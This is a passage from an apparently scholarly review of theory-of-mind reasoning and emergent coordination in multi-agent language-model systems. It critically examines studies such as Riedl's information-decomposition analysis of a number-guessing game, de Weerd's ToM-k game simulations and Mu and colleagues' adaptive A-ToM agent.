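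The interviews with individual agents provide better evidence of first-order reasoning. Maria had talked to Wolfgang many times, but without access to her general conclusions, she said she did not know what he would like for his birthday. With them, she suggested something related to composing music, which interested him. This ability came from a part of the agent's design and did not depend on the town as a whole.

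*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes much larger simulations in the game Minecraft, some with more than a thousand agents. Each agent had about ten modules, including one for "social awareness". In one test, a character called Lila spoke affectionately to an agent, then became annoyed, then affectionate again. The agent's estimate of her feelings followed these changes, but agents without the social awareness module lost track of them. In another test, a chef gave more food to the characters he thought valued him.

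The module also affected groups. In a society of 50 agents, removing it made relationships more neutral and agents' judgements of one another less accurate. In villages of 30 agents with identical personalities and a shared goal, the agents became farmers, miners, guards and engineers, and mostly kept these roles. Without the module, the roles were less varied and did not last.

Only a group can have a varied division of labour, but having one falls far short of attributing beliefs. The module built profiles of other agents, the agents used these to set their social goals, and GPT-4o then inferred each agent's role from those goals. Removing the module therefore also removed some of the information used to measure roles. A fairer control would keep the module but give each agent profiles from a different village.

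Altera measured feelings by having a language model score the summaries that agents wrote about one another, and did not ask questions about nested beliefs. Its report suggests that "second-order interactions" such as gossip may explain why groups judged their members more accurately than individuals did, but "second-order" here means hearing about someone from a third party. An agent can repeat gossip without considering what one agent thinks another believes.

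In 2026, large populations of agents also coordinated without being instructed to, but coordination alone does not show that agents attribute beliefs to one another. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes agents that divide up work without attributing beliefs to each other. Each agent decides whether to join the others or do something else based on which targets remain, which workstations are occupied and what its own role is. Hiding the other agents' past actions from an agent did not significantly reduce performance. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) proposes separating such cases from real reasoning about a partner by independently varying what an agent can see of its partner, what the two tell each other, and whether the agent explicitly predicts the partner's next action.

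## How can a group effect be told from the sum of its members?

When agents coordinate without being told to, they may be adapting to one another, or each may just be reacting to the same signal. What they write often fits both explanations, so Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for a statistical difference. Riedl had groups of GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game and measured how much information their guesses gave together that no single agent's guesses gave.

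### A game that identical players rarely win

Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. They cannot communicate, and they do not know how many others are playing or what the others guess. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose ten agents have a target of 127. If every agent guesses 12, the total is 120, which is too low, and if they all guess 13, it is 130, which is too high. Agents that think alike could alternate between these totals forever. To win, they have to make different guesses, for example with seven guessing 13 and three guessing 12. Riedl also simulated agents that all use binary search, guessing the middle of the range that is still possible. They succeeded only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

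The game is difficult only because several players share the task. One player who chose the total directly could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. A group that wins has therefore not outperformed a single agent, and Riedl does not claim that it has. In a separate experiment, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compare teams with single agents, giving both the same prompts, tools and computing budget (*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*).

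Groups can also win partly by luck. In 7,150 preliminary games, groups were more likely to succeed when Riedl raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. Random differences between agents can break the deadlock even if no agent reasons about the others.

For the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, agents got the rules and advice to use binary search.
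- In the persona condition, each agent also got a short description of a character, such as Andrej, a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- In the third condition, agents got a persona and a theory-of-mind prompt. It told them to think about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

### Information that no agent carries alone

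The study's central idea is synergy, which is easiest to see in the logical rule "exclusive or". Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose "high" or "low", and a light comes on only if their choices differ.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Light |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | off |
| low | high | on |
| high | low | on |
| high | high | off |

Someone who knows only that Agent 1 chose "high" can't tell whether the light is on, because Agent 2 is equally likely to have chosen either option. Each agent's choice alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the light. The two choices together determine whether the light is on, so they carry 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

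Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a general method for separating synergy from other kinds of information in 2010. It splits the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundancy, the information that either source provides by itself. U₁ is the information that only the first source provides, U₂ is the information that only the second provides, and S is synergy. If the two agents always made the same choice and the light came on whenever they chose "high", the whole bit would be redundancy. If the light depended only on Agent 1's choice, the bit would be part of U₁.

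Data alone cannot determine the four parts. An experimenter can measure the information in X₁, in X₂ and in both together, which gives three equations with four unknowns. A common solution is to define redundancy as the smaller of the two individual amounts. Synergy then follows:

S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + R

Statisticians have proposed many other definitions of redundancy, and some of the properties they want a definition to have are incompatible. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that a claim of synergy depends on which definition is chosen. It also depends on what the researcher treats as the parts, the outcome and the relevant length of time.

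### Pairs, triplets and the whole group

Before applying these ideas, Riedl converts each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target. With a target of 127, the equal share is 12.7, so a guess of 15 is 2.3 too high. The group error is the total minus the target. Because the games are short, Riedl sorts all these values into two categories, roughly "high" and "low". With more categories, many combinations would occur once or never, and chance patterns would look like information.

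Pairwise synergy is the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only when taken together. Riedl calculates it for all 45 pairs in a group and takes the median.

The whole-minus-parts score covers the whole group. If V is the group error and Xₖ is agent k's guess, the score is:

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The formula takes how well the current group error predicts the next error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts the next error. Suppose the current group error gives 0.8 bits of information about the next error, and each of the ten agents' guesses gives 0.05 bits. The score is 0.8 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.3 bits, so the group error provides more information than the separate contributions of the guesses added together.

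This score can miss synergy. If all ten agents carry the same 0.1 bits, the formula subtracts that information ten times and gives 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding the repeated information back. In this example, the correction adds nine copies of 0.1 bits, for a score of 0.7. The problem gets worse as groups grow, and it probably matters in Riedl's game, where all ten agents respond to the same feedback.

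Two further measures use groups of three agents. I₃ is the information that three agents' guesses together provide about the next group error. G₃ is I₃ minus the information provided by the most informative pair. If three agents provide 0.6 bits and two of them alone provide 0.6 bits, G₃ is zero because the third agent adds nothing. I₃ alone does not measure synergy, since it would also be high if three agents always moved together in a way that predicted the group's next error.

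### Shuffling the record of the game

Any of these numbers could be above zero by chance, so Riedl compares them with the same measures computed on shuffled data. The data can be pictured as a table with a row for every round and a column for every agent.

One test shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round, which leaves the group total for that round unchanged. If one agent usually guessed low while another guessed high, the shuffle destroys that pattern. Any structure that disappears must have depended on agents keeping their own roles.

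The other test cuts the table into blocks of two rounds and shuffles the blocks. This keeps each guess with the agent who made it but breaks many of the links between consecutive rounds. Any structure that disappears must have depended on the order of the rounds.

In the main text, Riedl says that the test over time preserves each agent's habits and breaks only the alignment between agents. But the appendix describes moving all the agents' guesses together, which also breaks up those habits. The difference matters because habits alone can look like pairwise synergy.

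For example, suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose "high" or "low", then repeat that choice in the next round, ignoring each other. Each agent's first choice carries 1 bit of information about the pair's next choices, and the two together carry 2 bits. The smaller individual amount is 1 bit, so the formula gives R = 1 and S = 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which is 1 bit of synergy even though neither agent affects the other.

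Riedl's main definition of redundancy differs slightly but gives the same result here. Riedl uses the "smaller amount" definition as a check, and calls it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But in the formula every extra bit of R adds a bit to S, so overestimating redundancy makes the check less conservative. Shuffling can correct for this only if it leaves each agent's habits intact.

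An experimenter could avoid much of this difficulty by changing the game instead of the record. For instance, one agent could play with nine recordings of guesses from an earlier game. The recordings would reflect the same habits as real agents' play but could not adapt, so any structure that needs mutual adaptation should disappear.

### What personas and the theory-of-mind prompt changed

In Riedl's main analysis, synergy appears in all three conditions, but the kind of structure differs between them. The p-values in the table come from tests across all the groups in a condition, after correcting for shuffled data and steady trends over time.

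| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory-of-mind prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-minus-parts score above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| I₃ above zero | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| G₃ | slightly positive (p = 0.026) | about zero | about zero |
| Lasting differences between agents | fewest groups | more groups | most groups |

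The last row comes from a separate statistical model, which tests whether some agents consistently guess higher than others or change their guesses at different rates. Personas made such differences more common, and the theory-of-mind prompt made them more common still. It did not matter which personas a group had, or how varied they were. Riedl concludes that a persona gives an agent a marker it can develop its own behaviour around. If so, a name or a number might work as well as a personal detail such as Andrej's love of classical music.

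I₃ was positive only under the theory-of-mind prompt, so three agents' guesses reliably predicted the next group error only in that condition. But G₃ was about zero, so the best pair of guesses usually predicted the error as well as all three did. Riedl concludes that the structure is mainly pairwise, and plausibly explains this by noting that agents cannot see one another's guesses, so each one adjusts to the overall feedback instead of to particular partners.

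Riedl also reports that "Total Stability" rises sharply with the prompt, but this is not additional evidence because Total Stability is nearly identical to I₃. It is I₃ divided by the uncertainty in the group error, which is about 1 bit when Riedl sorts the errors into two equal categories.

The prompt clearly affected I₃ in this experiment, but the reason is uncertain. The prompt told agents to look for the roles others were playing and to complement them, so Riedl partly built in the behaviour that the study then measured. The study also did not test the theory-of-mind prompt without personas, or equally long advice that did not mention other agents. An instruction such as "pick a role and keep to it" might have produced the same structure.

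The agents' written reasoning refers to others. One agent rounded its guess down because others might round up, and another expected its teammates to guess the numbers on either side of its own. A ToM-1 agent could make these predictions of what others will do. The published examples do not show an agent considering what others think about it.

### How strong is the evidence of synergy?

Only about 3.5% of groups have a whole-minus-parts score that is significant on its own (p < 0.05), and chance alone would produce about 5%. Riedl's combined test is still highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). It uses every group's p-value, so a slight tendency in many groups can add up to strong evidence. The result shows that the groups as a whole differ from shuffled data, but not which groups have synergy or whether the effect is large.

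The reported scores are also differences from the shuffled data, so a value above zero shows only that the real games scored higher than the shuffled ones, not that the group predicted its own future better than its members did.

The results for pairwise synergy depend heavily on the analysis. The table gives p-values for synergy above zero after different corrections.

| Analysis | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory-of-mind prompt |
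|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories, steady trends removed | significant | significant | 0.099 |
| Three categories, steady trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Three categories, binary-search behaviour removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

For the last row, Riedl subtracted what the simulated binary-search agents would have done. Only the theory-of-mind condition still showed synergy. Riedl considers this the stricter test, because agents that all follow binary search and receive the same feedback will behave in related ways without adapting to one another. On this view, much of the synergy in the plain and persona conditions did not come from coordination.

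That would make the prompt's effect more interesting, but a p-value of 0.025 is weak support when a study runs so many tests. The middle row uses the same games and three categories, and shows no sign of synergy with the prompt. Riedl attributes this to sparse data. In a later summary of the study, Riedl and Rosas write that theory-of-mind prompts shift coordination "toward synergy dominance". The original results are less clear, because the prompt produced the fewest groups with significant pairwise synergy, and Riedl describes the stable groups as "informationally redundant".

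*Flickering Emergences* (Varley, 2022) shows that a system can have synergy on average but lack it in particular states. Riedl's measures average over the rounds of a game, so they do not show whether a group was coordinating in the round when it found the target.

### Did the structure help groups win?

The theory-of-mind prompt changed how GPT-4.1 agents behaved as a group, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

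Testing whether synergy helps is hard because a group stops playing as soon as it wins. Struggling groups play more rounds and have more time to develop patterns, which can make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished before then.

Neither measure predicted success by itself, but groups that had more of both tended to do better (p = 0.014). This makes sense in the game because when the total is too high, enough agents have to lower their guesses, which makes their behaviour similar, but they must not all lower them by the same amount.

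Riedl also estimated the prompt's indirect effect, which is the change in success due to the prompt increasing synergy. The estimate was about 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 7 points (p = 0.053), just short of the usual threshold for significance. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both synergy and success. More careful reasoning by an agent might improve both, for example, and the analysis could then wrongly attribute the whole gain to synergy.

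### Small models fail and a reasoning model gets stuck

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each combination of model and condition. The table gives the percentage of groups that found the target.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory-of-mind prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
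| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas raised the success rate of every model, but adding the theory-of-mind prompt then lowered it for three of the four. With only 100 groups per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the results give little reason to expect that telling agents to think about one another will help them succeed.

Most groups of Llama 8B agents kept swinging between too high and too low. Riedl attributes this to the model's weaker theory of mind, but a small model is worse at many things, and the study did not test theory of mind separately. Between 80% and 92% of the Llama 8B groups had significant differences between agents, about as many as with the more successful models, so having different roles is not enough if the roles do not fit together.

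I₃ does not track success across models either. The combined test for I₃ was highly significant for Llama 8B, which usually lost, but not for Qwen3, which won more than half its games. Riedl suggests that Qwen3's agents got stuck in their own reasoning and so could not align with one another.

Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops. In one pattern, an agent was told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and looked for a whole number between them. It did not take into account that the feedback concerned the group's total and that the others had changed their guesses. Other agents took this into account but could not predict what the rest of the group would do next. They tried to combine binary search with adjusting to the group, found that the two conflicted, and started again.

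Some agents decided to treat the others as constant. Riedl considers this the most sophisticated response because it avoids an endless chain of guesses about one another's guesses, but it also makes them ToM-0 agents. In this game, agents that reason less about others may do better than agents that keep guessing what the others will guess.

The Qwen3 agents could get stuck reconsidering their guesses, so to make the experiment workable, Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. This instruction may also have changed how they played, because keeping the same number can be a good strategy.

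### When standing still helps

Groups of people use that strategy without being told to. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with earlier human players in a version of the same game. Groups had 2 to 17 players and up to 15 rounds to find each target. In half the games, players also learned how far the total was from the target.

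In those games, 19% of people in the largest groups kept the same number from start to finish, which left fewer players to coordinate. If ten players hear that the total is 20 too high and all of them subtract 20, the new total is 180 too low. If only one subtracts 20 and the other nine keep their numbers, the group wins. No model player in any condition kept the same number for a whole game. When the total was 10 too high, human groups typically lowered it by about 8, while model groups lowered it by about 14.

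The models sometimes did better than people. When players heard only "too high" or "too low", as in Riedl's game, DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned step by step solved 45% of games in the largest groups, compared with 35% for people. But people gained much more than the models from hearing the exact error, and they improved from one game to the next, which the models generally did not.

Maini and colleagues also tried instructions similar to Riedl's theory-of-mind prompt, telling agents to develop a consistent role that differed from the others' and to react less if the rest of the group seemed to be reacting too much. They also told agents the group's total. In groups of two or three, these changes made games longer in five of six comparisons. Mixing different models in one group made players more varied but did not improve performance.

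Training had a clearer effect. Maini and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for repeating its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. Before this training, the model almost never repeated a guess, while the most heavily trained version almost always did. Versions with an intermediate amount of training often solved the most games. A group can therefore coordinate better when its members change their minds less often, which requires little or no theory of mind.

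The study by Maini and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent test of Riedl's work, but it is not a replication. It used different models and group sizes, and it did not calculate synergy, I₃ or G₃. Its results cast doubt on whether advice about roles helps groups win, but they cannot confirm or refute the changes in group-level structure that Riedl reports.

### Group-level structure without beliefs

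Synergy in a group does not show that its members have minds, let alone that they reason about one another's minds. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) introduced the whole-minus-parts score that Riedl uses, and applied it to systems that have no beliefs.

One was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. Some patterns of cells persist or travel across the grid. Rosas and colleagues started with two such patterns on a collision course and found that the types of pattern on the grid predicted what would remain after the collision better than the individual cells did, with a score of 0.58 bits.

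They also simulated a flock of ten birds that followed three rules: fly towards the centre of the flock, avoid the nearest neighbour, and head in the same direction as nearby birds. When the tendency to avoid neighbours was moderate, the score for the flock's centre was positive. When it was weak, the birds circled together and their movements were too similar for the score to detect any synergy. Riedl's groups also had ten members, and a positive score alone doesn't show that they were reasoning about one another, since simulated birds following simple rules can produce one too. Riedl also warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition.

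A pattern that requires three agents is third-order in the statistical sense, which is unrelated to layers of belief. For example, if three lights are wired so that an even number of them is always on, the pattern involves all three, even though lights have no beliefs.

Agents can also reason about each other's beliefs without showing synergy. Suppose two friends lose each other in a town, and each goes to the station because each thinks the other will expect to find them there. They have reasoned about nested beliefs, but if they always choose the station, their choices never vary and so carry no information, synergistic or otherwise. Measures like Riedl's would not detect this reasoning.

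Measuring synergy also cannot distinguish an ability that exists only in a group from one that the group drew out of a member. Riedl and Rosas discuss an experiment by Riedl and Ben Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and with an AI system. People did better with the system even on questions it could not answer by itself. The system may only have helped them remember or work out answers they could have reached alone. Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy by definition, because the information appears only when both take part. Information decomposition can therefore show that an interaction mattered, but an experimenter still has to test whether a member could have succeeded alone with better prompting.

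Evidence of nested belief in the guessing game would require a different experiment. For example, an experimenter could tell an agent in one game that a teammate thinks the agent intends to keep its number, and in another game that the teammate thinks it intends to change, keeping everything else the same. If the agent's guesses depended on the message in a way that helped the group, that would be evidence that it was using a second-order belief, whether the group's synergy rose, fell or stayed the same.

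## When does deeper reasoning about others pay, and can learning produce it?

Reasoning more deeply about others takes effort and does not always improve an agent's results. Riedl's theory-of-mind prompt, for example, changed how groups of agents behaved without clearly helping them win. It is easier to see when depth helps in simulations with simple programs, because the researcher sets how deeply each program can reason. In competitive games, most of the benefit comes from the first two layers of reasoning. In cooperative games, the best depth depends on how deeply the partner reasons.

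### Outguessing an opponent

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) describes software agents that repeatedly play competitive games against each other. Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors have both mostly played paper so far. Agents that reason to different depths would choose their next moves as follows.

| Agent | What it expects of its opponent | Its move |
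|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | The opponent usually plays paper, so it will play paper again. | scissors |
| ToM-1 | The opponent expects my usual paper, so it will play scissors. | rock |
| ToM-2 | The opponent thinks I will play scissors against its usual paper, so it will play rock. | paper |
| ToM-3 | The opponent thinks I expect scissors and will play rock, so it will play paper. | scissors |

The ToM-0 agent learns from its opponent's past moves but attributes no beliefs or goals to it. The deeper agents also keep the shallower predictions and learn which ones to trust. For each depth above zero, an agent has a confidence c between 0 and 1, which rises after a correct prediction and falls after a wrong one:

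correct: c ← λ + (1 − λ) × c

wrong: c ← (1 − λ) × c

Here λ is the agent's learning speed. If a deeper theory-of-mind prediction and a shallower one were both correct, the agent does not change its confidence in the deeper one, so it is less likely to overestimate its opponent.

In one of the paper's examples, a ToM-1 agent predicts from past games a 50% chance that its opponent will play rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. From this alone, it would play paper. But it also considers what the opponent expects it to play, and concludes that the opponent's best move is paper. Its confidence in this second prediction is 0.9, so it raises the probability of paper to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 93% and plays scissors. If the opponent does play paper and λ is 0.6, the agent's confidence rises to 0.96.

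De Weerd and colleagues ran 500 series of 20 games for each combination of learning speeds. ToM-1 agents beat ToM-0 agents in most cases, and won almost every round when both learned quickly. ToM-2 agents had a slightly smaller advantage over ToM-1 agents, but ToM-3 agents were only a little better than ToM-2 agents and lost to some slow learners. When ToM-4 agents played ToM-3 agents, the faster learner usually won.

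The game might have caused this limit. With only three moves, an agent can make at most three different predictions, and in the table the ToM-3 agent plays the same move as the ToM-0 agent. De Weerd and colleagues therefore tried a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other. The extra moves helped ToM-3 agents against opponents that never learned, but their lead over ToM-2 agents generally remained small.

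In another version with five moves, each move loses to two others. Theory of mind helped less there, because an agent that knows what its opponent believes still cannot tell which of two equally good replies the opponent will choose. Deeper reasoning therefore helps only if the opponent is predictable, and cannot help against one who chooses at random.

The fourth game requires planning. Each player has tokens numbered one to five and uses one per round, and the higher token wins. On a scale from −1 to 1, ToM-2 agents' average lead over ToM-1 agents was 0.13 smaller than ToM-1 agents' average lead over ToM-0 agents. ToM-3 agents scored above 0.1 only against ToM-2 agents that did not learn, and ToM-4 agents mostly tied with ToM-3 agents.

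De Weerd and colleagues explain the limit by following a game between a ToM-2 and a ToM-3 agent. Both start by playing like ToM-0 agents. Each notices that its first-order predictions are correct and starts playing like a ToM-1 agent, and then, for the same reason, like a ToM-2 agent. The ToM-2 agent can then no longer predict its opponent, so it loses confidence in all its theory-of-mind predictions and goes back to playing like a ToM-0 agent. The ToM-3 agent tries to exploit this by playing like a ToM-1 agent, which the ToM-2 agent can predict again. The ToM-2 agent therefore keeps changing its strategy, and the ToM-3 agent has trouble adapting.

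Even first-order reasoning is not always the best use of an agent's resources. In rock-paper-scissors, the agents seemed to gain more from a better memory of past moves than from representing the opponent's mental states. In the token game, theory of mind had benefits that memory could not replace.

### Agreeing on a signal

The same researchers, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, also studied cooperation in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*. Two players each have a counter on a board of nine squares, and only the sender knows where both counters should end up. The sender moves first, and its route is the only message the receiver gets. The pair plays until it has succeeded with all 56 combinations of targets. The table gives the average number of failures before that point.

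| Sender | ToM-0 receiver | ToM-1 receiver | ToM-2 receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | 771 | 49 | 290 |
| ToM-1 | 221 | 139 | 108 |
| ToM-2 | 258 | 52 | 144 |

Two ToM-0 agents do worse than chance because they draw different lessons from a failure. Suppose the sender moves right, up, left and left, and the receiver wrongly goes to square 6. The sender concludes that this route makes the receiver go to square 6, and will use it when square 6 is the target. But the receiver concludes that the route does not mean square 6, and will go somewhere else the next time it sees the route.

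A ToM-1 receiver avoids much of this confusion by asking why the sender chose a route. If the sender takes a new route, the receiver infers that the target has probably changed, since the sender would otherwise have repeated a route that had already worked. But when the sender also reasons about the receiver, failures rise from 49 to 139. In every row and column of the table, the pair with the fewest failures has reasoning depths that differ by one.

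The results changed when senders preferred short routes that passed through the receiver's target. ToM-0 receivers gained nothing, because they do not consider why a sender would choose such a route. A ToM-0 sender now failed only 7 times on average with a ToM-1 receiver. A ToM-2 sender never failed with a ToM-1 or ToM-2 receiver, because it could work out how the receiver would interpret each route and avoid ambiguous ones.

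This perfect score depends on the sender and receiver sharing a preference. The agents predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, so a receiver understands the sender's habit only because it would have the same habit if it were the sender. De Weerd and colleagues did not test receivers whose preferences differed from the sender's.

Negotiation combines competition and cooperation. In *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017), agents trade without knowing each other's goals. First-order theory of mind was of limited use, partly because a first-order agent made deals possible that benefited a stubborn partner without theory of mind more than itself. Second-order theory of mind helped a great deal, since an agent could consider what its partner would learn about its interests from its offers. People who negotiated with these agents also used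 second-order reasoning spontaneously when the agent was capable of it.

### When two agents must choose differently

Mu and colleagues found a similar effect of reasoning depth in language-model agents playing their game in which one player must choose A and the other B. Each success earns 5 points and a game lasts 15 rounds, so the maximum score is 75. In one version, an agent remembers only its partner's last choice.

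Suppose both players have just chosen A. A ToM-0 agent sees that its partner chose A and switches to B. A ToM-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. If both are ToM-1 agents, each waits for the other to switch, and they choose A forever. Two ToM-0 agents switch every time and also never score. A ToM-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, and it fails with a ToM-0 agent because both switch. When a ToM-0 agent meets a ToM-1 agent, one switches, the other stays, and they score in every round.

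Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times with Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested a version in which agents knew how often their partner had chosen each option, a grid in which one agent had to step aside to let the other pass, and a game in which two cooks make onion soup. The table gives points for the first two tasks and steps to completion for the grid and the soup game, which have limits of 30 and 100 steps respectively.

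| Pair | Last choice only | Count of choices | Grid | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 and ToM-0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| ToM-1 and ToM-1 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| ToM-2 and ToM-2 | 0 | 12.3 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-2 | 0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-1 | 75 | 75 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| ToM-1 and ToM-2 | 75 | 75 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

The scores in the choice game follow almost directly from the definition of a ToM-k agent, so they mainly show that the language model followed its instructions. The grid and the kitchen are better evidence, because the agents could have failed there for many other reasons. But Mu and colleagues made the kitchen symmetrical, so both cooks try to do the same thing more often. A simple convention, such as "the first player goes first", would prevent many of these collisions without any theory of mind.

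### Estimating a partner's depth

An agent that meets a new partner does not know how deeply that partner reasons. Mu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive agent, A-ToM, which predicts the partner's next action separately for a ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2 partner. After each round, it checks which predictions were correct. It then chooses an action to fit the prediction it weights most heavily.

They tested two rules for deciding which prediction to trust. "Follow the leader" always uses the one with the fewest errors so far. "Hedge" gives each prediction a starting weight of 1 and multiplies it by about 0.37 after every error. It then picks a prediction at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

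For example, suppose the partner is a ToM-0 agent in the choice game. The ToM-0 and ToM-2 predictions are the same, and both are correct. The ToM-1 prediction is wrong, so the chance that Hedge uses it falls from 33% to 16% after one round and 6% after two. The agent doesn't need to find out whether its partner is ToM-0 or ToM-2, because the best response to both is the same.

Follow the leader scored 70 to 75 points with partners of fixed depth, and Hedge scored 70 to 73. The difference was much larger when an A-ToM agent played with a copy of itself.

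| Two copies of A-ToM | Last choice only | Count of choices | Grid | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | 0 | 0 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Hedge | 68.2 | 64.3 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

Follow the leader fails because both copies learn the same thing at the same time. Suppose both have chosen A and each assumes its partner is a ToM-0 agent. Each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A. Each then notices that its partner behaved like a ToM-1 agent, expects it to stay again, and switches to B. Both have adapted to their partner's behavior in the previous round, but their partner has changed in the same way. Hedge's random choices let the two copies do different things, and once they score, they usually keep scoring.

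Random choice may therefore matter more here than estimating the partner's depth. Two players who tossed a coin after every failure and repeated their choices after every success would average about 70 points, slightly more than the two Hedge agents. A-ToM's advantage is that it also works with partners that neither toss coins nor adapt.

Matching depths mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option, C, and made the language model's choices more random. In the version with one round of memory, mismatched pairs scored between 40.5 and 66 points, and matched pairs between 46.5 and 74. One matched pair, with a ToM-1 agent playing first and a ToM-2 agent second, scored lower than four of the five mismatched pairs. Purely random choices would average 50 points, since two players choosing among three options differ two thirds of the time. Mu and colleagues made both changes at once,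 so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Does greater depth make agents less cooperative?

Some researchers blame "overthinking" when agents that reason more deeply do worse. Shao, Yuan and colleagues simulated a software team in *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024), with four engineers and a project manager who reasoned at first or second order. They reported that the second-order manager was less cooperative, but they measured cooperation as the percentage of engineers whose actions the manager predicted correctly. A manager could score highly by correctly predicting that the engineers would ignore its instructions.

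The difference also depended on the programming problems. On a set called HumanEval, the second-order manager made worse predictions than the first-order manager in the fifth round with all five language models tested. With Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, it scored 57%, compared with 67%. On another set, MBPP, it did better with two models, worse with one and equally well with the other two.

Shao and colleagues then let the manager choose engineers based on how well it had predicted their actions. Its score rose, as expected, since it could drop the engineers it predicted badly. By the fifth round on HumanEval, the second-order manager did better than the first-order one with four of the five models and equally well with the other.

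Their teams also wrote slightly better code. On HumanEval, 85.4% of solutions passed with the original MetaGPT system, 87.2% with a first-order manager who chose engineers, and 90.0% with a second-order one. Shao and colleagues did not report how well the teams programmed when the manager used theory of mind but could not choose engineers, so the benefit of theory of mind alone is unknown.

What counts as "overthinking" can be subjective, as a separate experiment with debates shows. A first-order debater expected its teammates to make common arguments against the death penalty, so it chose one that would complement them. A second-order debater expected its teammates to build on its own earlier points, so it introduced new issues. Shao and colleagues call the second debater's choice worse cooperation, but it could be a sensible way to divide the work.

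*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the level-k method from economics to language models. Mu and colleagues cite it among studies in which greater depth did not always improve performance. An agent can lose by assuming that its opponents are more sophisticated than they are. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, for example, a player who says 15 loses to one who says 22 if everyone else says 33. A deep reasoner may therefore score low because it misjudged the other players, not because it reasoned badly.

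### What did the designer supply, and what did the agent learn?

Some researchers think theory of mind evolved because it helped people outwit rivals, and others think it evolved because it helped people cooperate. The simulations by de Weerd and colleagues make both ideas more plausible, and suggest why evolution might produce only a few layers of reasoning about others. But their agents do not reproduce or mutate. The researchers set each agent's maximum depth of reasoning, and the agent could learn only what others tend to do and which of its own predictions to trust. The simulations therefore show when natural selection could favour deeper reasoning, but not how the ability could arise.

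A-ToM also starts with three ready-made models of its partner. It learns which one fits while the language model itself stays the same, and this is enough to adapt to unfamiliar partners. In the cooking game, Mu and colleagues paired it with various partners, including an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The table gives each agent's average time over its partners.

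| Agent | Steps |
|---|---|
| A-ToM, follow the leader | 48.1 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 49.1 |
| A-ToM, Hedge | 49.2 |
| Simple planning program | 54.1 |
| ToM-1 | 56.0 |
| ToM-2 | 60.4 |
| ToM-0 | 64.6 |

The trained agent did about as well as A-ToM without being given a model of its partners. A-ToM mostly classified it as a ToM-0 agent, and Mu and colleagues conclude that it has no genuine theory of mind. Their evidence is weak, because A-ToM only checks which of three patterns an agent's actions resemble, and ToM-0 and ToM-2 agents often act alike. But good teamwork with several partners does not show that training has produced theory of mind either, since an agent might succeed through habits that suit most cooks, such as moving out of the way.

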